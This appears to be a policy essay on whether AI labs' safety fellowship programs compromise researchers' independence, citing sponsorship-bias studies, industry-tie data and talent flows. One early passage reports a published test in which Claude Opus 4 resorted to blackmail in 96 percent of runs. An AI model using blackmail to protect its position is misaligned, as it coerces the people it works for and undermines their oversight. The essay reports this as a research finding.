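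The tobacco comparison fails on the choice of research subject. The tobacco council wouldn't pay for research that described its sponsors' product as addictive. By contrast, Anthropic paid fellows to look for dangerous behavior in models including its own, and then published a 96 percent blackmail rate for Claude Opus 4.

The concern about independence is stronger when applied to the choice of research questions. Nearly all the projects that Anthropic advertises assume that companies will keep building more capable models, and aim to make those models safer. A fellow who wanted to collect evidence that Anthropic should stop building them would probably have trouble finding a mentor to propose that project. This is a guess, since there is no published case of a fellow asking. But it may not be a coincidence that the *AI 2027* scenario began in an outside program.

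Some critics within the AI safety community accuse the labs of safetywashing, or presenting capabilities research as safety research. In 2025 they pointed to two of the six papers from a recent round of Anthropic's fellowship. One showed that reasoning models sometimes do worse when they think for longer, and the other described a way to train models without human labels. Defenders counted only one of the six as clearly off topic and thought the other disputed paper was useful for both safety and capabilities. They added that research often goes in unexpected directions and that fellows should be free to publish interesting findings. Both sides had a point, but the argument is now dated because Anthropic openly recruits for capabilities work under the program's name.

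Universities are the usual alternative to company-run programs. In *Studying People to Study AI*, a policy manager at a nonprofit said they fund student fellowships at universities because universities provide ethical oversight and neutrality. Other interviewees doubted the rigor of companies' own research. But one suspected that the AI safety community is prejudiced against traditional academia because the community thinks much of the good research has come from elsewhere. University advisers also have agendas, and doctoral students depend on them for years, while company programs last months.

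### Findings that embarrass the host

A fellow who hopes for a job at the company has a reason not to embarrass it. The best measurements of how a sponsor's interests can affect results come from drug research. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Cochrane, an organization that summarizes medical evidence, drew on 75 papers comparing company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies.

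| Comparison with other studies | Risk ratio | 95 percent interval | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsored study finds that the product works | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | Moderate |
| Sponsored study reaches a favorable conclusion | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | Low |
| Conclusions of sponsored study agree with its results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | Not graded in the summary |

A risk ratio of 1.27 means that if half the independent studies of a drug found that it worked, about 64 percent of the sponsored ones would.

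The reviewers couldn't explain the gap with the usual checks for poor methods. Sponsored studies were no worse at assigning patients to treatments and were better at concealing who got which treatment. The bias seems to enter through choices that a checklist misses. In a safety paper, such choices might include testing a company's safeguard against last year's jailbreaks or describing a mixed result favorably in the abstract.

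These figures apply best to fellows who test their host's own models or safeguards, because a drug trial usually tests a product whose sales are at stake. Most Anthropic fellows work on open models from other developers, and a bad result for Qwen does not hurt Anthropic.

Alarming results can also help a sponsor such as Anthropic, which has built its reputation on taking AI risks seriously. Its blackmail study is the standard example of a company publishing research that made its own model look bad, but several competitors' models did nearly as badly. The study reflected poorly on the whole industry and supported Anthropic's message that these systems need careful handling.

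A fellow's paper about a fault found only in Claude, published before Anthropic had a fix, would be better evidence of independence. Kutasov and his colleagues later traced the blackmail to a gap in Claude's training, which reflects on Anthropic alone. However, they were Anthropic staff, and they wrote about it after newer Claude models had begun to pass the test.

There is some direct evidence that Google has pressured its scientists over what they publish. Abdalla and Abdalla cite leaked internal documents in which the company told them to "strike a positive tone" and to consult its policy and public relations teams before publishing on certain subjects. The documents date from 2020 or earlier, and it isn't clear whether Google still has these rules. If it does, they would also apply to student researchers, who are employees, and a student on a 12-week post would find it hard to object.

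Staff do sometimes criticize their employers publicly. In September 2026 the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon quit and wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives" by racing toward superintelligence. Fortune (2026) reported that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight and that two current Anthropic employees responded in agreement. Those two are the more useful evidence because they still had jobs to lose. But a few weeks later OpenAI fired three safety researchers, though it says it did so for mishandling sensitive information. A fellow waiting for an offer has less security than any of these people and would probably give the firings more weight than Coxon's posts.

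Lab researchers often answer the general charge by pointing to their colleagues' motives. Many of them joined the safety field because they feared what AI could do, and they say it is far-fetched that such people would knowingly publish slanted work. Critics mostly agree, but say they are worried about bias that people seldom notice in themselves. They argue that a statistician at a tobacco company also started out with honest teachers and good intentions. If the critics are right, sincerity and the absence of whistleblowers are weak evidence that the research is unbiased, and the only way to find out is to look at the papers.

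A researcher could use Cochrane's method to compare papers on Claude by Anthropic's fellows with those by outsiders. The researcher would collect every paper on Claude from, say, 2025 and 2026, and have readers who don't know who wrote them record whether each paper found a serious fault and whether its abstract matched its results. There may still be few fellows' papers on Claude, but each cohort adds more.

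### Company money and company models

*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) makes the broadest argument about dependence. Scientists who study how technology affects people need data that companies produce and control. The same companies fund much of the research and may face regulation based on its findings. Few other sciences are in this position.

Abdalla and Abdalla looked up all 267 tenure-track research professors of computer science at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto and recorded their financial ties to 14 technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Their broader definition of a tie included grants, support during graduate school, and any past job with one of the companies, even an internship.

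| Professors | Kind of tie | Share where the authors could tell | Share of the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| All computer science | Direct funding | 77 of 149 (52%) | 29% |
| With an AI ethics paper | Direct funding | 19 of 33 (58%) | 39% |
| All computer science | Any financial tie | 125 of 148 (84%) | 47% |
| With an AI ethics paper | Any financial tie | 32 of 33 (97%) | 65% |

People quote the 97 percent figure most often, and it needs the most care. It excludes 16 of the 49 ethics professors because their websites didn't have enough information to tell whether they had a tie. If none of the 16 had one, the share would be 65 percent, which is still high. The four universities are also among the richest in the world, and Abdalla and Abdalla warn against generalizing from them.

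Companies had directly funded 48 of the 83 professors who work on any kind of AI, also 58 percent. So they were no more likely to fund the ethicists than their colleagues in AI. That suggests companies were funding a fashionable subject more than trying to win over critics. The study didn't test whether funded professors wrote different things from unfunded ones.

A fellow depends on one company much more than these professors do, but for much less time. A professor may hold one company grant among several and can't easily lose her job over a paper. A lab fellow gets all her income, compute and supervision from a single company for 17 weeks. After that she no longer depends on it, unless she wants something from the company, such as a job or a reference.

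There are also few possible funders. Campus Technology pointed out that Microsoft and Meta have been expanding their grants and academic partnerships while Anthropic, OpenAI and Google run their own programs, so a researcher who avoids one company's money may end up taking another's.

Reliance on companies' models limits criticism in a more practical way. A fellow who studies a commercial model through its API can't see inside it, and if the company changes or retires the model, nobody can repeat her experiment. Abdalla and Abdalla concede that critical research is nearly impossible unless companies grant access to systems they treat as trade secrets, so academics who want to do useful work must accept a conflict of interest. The two authors would prefer laws that force companies to open their systems to researchers with no ties to them.

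Anthropic's open-source circuit tracing library, which came out of its fellows program, is a good partial answer to the concern that company-run programs weaken the field's independence. Critics in any country can use it without the company's permission, and several groups with no obvious tie to the program have built on it. But the library works only on open models, so outsiders still cannot use it to examine Claude.

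The Next Web questioned whether OpenAI's fellowship for outsiders can stand in for safety research inside the company. It can't for questions that require internal access, but a company might still find it convenient to point to the fellowship when asked about the teams it closed. Abdalla and Abdalla describe tobacco companies doing something similar in a 1990 trial, where they showed jurors a list of the universities and medical schools their council had funded. Those grants were real, as are OpenAI's stipends, so outsiders should judge the fellowship separately from the company's internal safety work.

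### Where the people go

In a 2023 paper in *Science*, Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson found that the share of new AI PhDs from North American universities who went into industry rose from 21 percent in 2004 to almost 70 percent in 2020, and that companies' hiring of AI professors had risen eightfold since 2006. In MIT Sloan's account of the study, Thompson said that universities were getting priced out of the field.

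Pay has risen a great deal since then, at least for a few people. Schneier on Security's *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”* (2026) cites a reported offer from Meta of $250 million to a single researcher. According to *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers*, young, highly cited scholars at leading institutions are the most likely to leave for industry, and their research afterward tends to be less novel and less influential. Part of that decline may come from secrecy, since a study of published papers misses work that companies keep to themselves. The effect on the rest of the field is much the same, because outsiders can't use unpublished research.

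These studies cover all of AI, of which safety is a small part, and "industry" in the *Science* paper includes much more than the frontier labs. Almost 70 percent of AI PhDs were already leaving universities before Anthropic existed, so the labs' fellowships can't have caused that movement, though they may add to it.

The programs supply the labs with researchers. More than 35 percent of past Anthropic fellows joined the company, and in 2025 its staff said the fellowship was probably its main source of recruits for safety jobs. Some mentors, including Sam Bowman and Samuel Marks, also worked on safety outside the labs before joining Anthropic. When people like them move to a lab, a university or nonprofit loses a supervisor as well as a researcher.

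People also move in the other direction. Joseph Bloom went from MATS to the UK AI Security Institute, and Anthropic says it has supported many fellows in full-time safety work at other organizations. Outside groups recruit through fellowships too. Evans, a mentor on the subliminal learning study, has told people who want to join his research group to apply through Astra and said he expected to hire some of its fellows.

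Whether a program takes safety researchers away from other organizations depends on what its fellows would have done otherwise. In a hypothetical group of 100 fellows, 35 join the lab, 30 take safety jobs elsewhere and the rest leave the field. If 40 would have worked on safety outside the labs anyway, universities, institutes and evaluators end up with 10 fewer people, although the field as a whole gains 25. If only 20 would have done so, the outside organizations gain 10. The loss can come from admitting a postdoc who already evaluates models for a government institute, but not from admitting the physics student considered earlier, who has never worked on safety.

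Nobody has published the numbers needed for this calculation. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* collected more than 600 profiles of people from MATS and other fellowships, but lists two of the most important questions as open: how many alumni remain in safety work after one, two or three years, and which programs send the most people to which labs.

### Who gets in

In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, the columnist Olson (2026) gave a rough estimate that the people working to make AI safe might all fit on one transatlantic flight, or perhaps 300 to 400 people on a large airliner. Anthropic has admitted more than 200 fellows since early 2025, so if the estimate is even close, the field is small enough for a single program to change its makeup.

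Selection is also concentrated for reasons that have little to do with the labs' intentions. Constellation has been involved in admissions for Anthropic, OpenAI and Astra, and several programs have used the same kind of timed coding test. Suppose three programs each wrongly reject one in five good applicants. If their mistakes are unrelated, only one in 125 good applicants who apply to all three would be rejected by all of them, but that rises to one in five if the programs rely on the same test and make the same mistakes.

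In the data on more than 600 alumni, about 21 percent had done at least one other fellowship. A second program can make sense for someone who needs more training, but repeat participation also means that an early acceptance or rejection can have lasting effects.

Researchers who see few possible employers have reason not to annoy any of them. Brookings, in an article on industry's influence over AI research, warned that concentrating the leading models in a few companies could lead to monopsony, a market in which one or a few buyers have most of the power. For now, though, the labs compete so hard for staff that a researcher who falls out with one can often move to another. Arthur Conmy, for example, moved from Google DeepMind to Anthropic, though nothing suggests he had fallen out with DeepMind.

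Applicants also select themselves. People who believe nobody should build these systems are unlikely to apply to a company that builds them, and Anthropic's 2026 listing asked for candidates interested in working there full time. Former fellows may therefore agree with the labs for reasons that have nothing to do with the fellowship. Any survey of their opinions should include rejected applicants, since they were also willing to apply.

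The companies' defenders reply, probably correctly, that most of these places wouldn't exist without the companies. Few funders would offer a physicist with no machine learning papers a full stipend and a compute budget of nearly the same size, and the labs have asked for fewer credentials than a good PhD program does. Newcomers can also enter the field through other programs. Judging by the size of its cohorts, MATS may well admit more newcomers each year than Anthropic does, and since most of its mentors work outside the three big labs, people outside those labs choose most of its participants.

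### Safeguards and how to check them

Some arrangements would reduce these risks regardless of the motives of the people involved. The table shows which programs are publicly known to have them.

| Safeguard | Anthropic Fellows Program | OpenAI Safety Fellowship | Google student posts | MATS and Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentors from outside the company | On some projects | None announced | No | Most mentors |
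| Separate paymaster | An outside employer in 2025, but Anthropic's money | Not stated | No | Yes |
| Written publication rights | Agreement not public | Agreement not public | Company review | Depends on the mentor's employer |
| Disclosure of funding in papers | Often | No papers yet | Through the author's affiliation | Varies |
| Outcomes for every participant | Overall rates only | None yet | None found | Selected accounts |
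| Government or philanthropic money | No | No | In part, in the Research Ready scheme | Yes, at least for Astra |

Outsiders can check whether a program uses outside mentors by comparing its mentor list with the affiliations on finished papers. Evans's name on the subliminal learning study shows that Anthropic has allowed outside mentors, and later papers would show it if the practice continued. An outside mentor helps a fellow most if the mentor can keep advising the fellow after the company loses interest in the result.

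Fellows hired through an outside firm may still depend on the AI company for their pay. When Anthropic used an outside partner to hire its US fellows in 2025, the partner signed the contract, but the money and the decisions presumably still came from Anthropic. MATS and Constellation, by contrast, choose their own fellows and pay them regardless of what a mentor's employer thinks. The difference is who could stop the stipend if the company disliked a result.

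Publication rights are the hardest safeguard for outsiders to check, because fellows' agreements aren't public. A company could easily publish its agreement with the names left blank. Facebook set a useful standard in 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg told Congress that the company would have no prior control over what a group of independent academics published about social media and elections. An AI company could make the same promise to its fellows, with an exception for confidential information, and outsiders could then hold the company to it.

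Anyone can check disclosure by searching a fellow's papers for a note about the program. Experience elsewhere suggests that many of these notes will be missing. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026), researchers with ten years of industry ties disclosed them in about 58 percent of their papers, only 6 percentage points more than those with one year of ties, and the difference could easily be due to chance. In an example closer to AI safety, *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) reports that five of the 17 people who wrote a prominent AI policy proposal, including Meta's vice president of AI research, had company ties that the proposal didn't disclose.

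A good disclosure would include who paid for the stipend and the compute, and whether the company read the draft before publication. Abdalla and Abdalla think disclosure alone does little, since it only alerts readers to a problem, and they want universities to cut or severely limit their ties with industry. Fellows can't do that, because the program is itself such a tie. But disclosure also lets reviewers compare sponsored research with other research. Cochrane's reviewers could do this for drug studies only because they could find out which were sponsored, and nobody will be able to do it for AI safety if fellows don't mention the program in their papers.

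None of the programs appears to publish outcomes for every participant. OpenAI came closest when it reported on all eight of its first Scholars. With more than 200 fellows, Anthropic could publish a table without names, listing each person's cohort, workstream, publications after a year, and type of employer after one and two years. Outsiders could spot-check it against public profiles and use it to calculate answers to most of the questions now in dispute, including how much the programs drain other employers.

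Money from governments or charities is the most thorough safeguard because it removes the company from the program. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson suggested public computing resources, public datasets and support for keeping top researchers in universities, and cited Canada's funded research chairs as a program that works. They wanted universities to be able to audit companies' models or build alternatives, and didn't think academia needed any particular share of research to do that. The same reasoning would favor publicly funded safety fellowships whose participants have access to the labs' models, but that access would require the labs' cooperation or a law.

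Charitable funding for safety work can also be tied to the labs. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth, presumably mostly company shares, and some of that money will probably reach AI safety groups. A fellowship could then be formally independent of Anthropic while its budget rose and fell with the company's valuation. Funders' public grant lists show who paid whom, but seldom where the funder's own money came from. Over the next few years, researchers could usefully track what share of safety groups' income comes from people who hold shares in the labs, and whether groups that call for binding limits on the labs grow more slowly than others.
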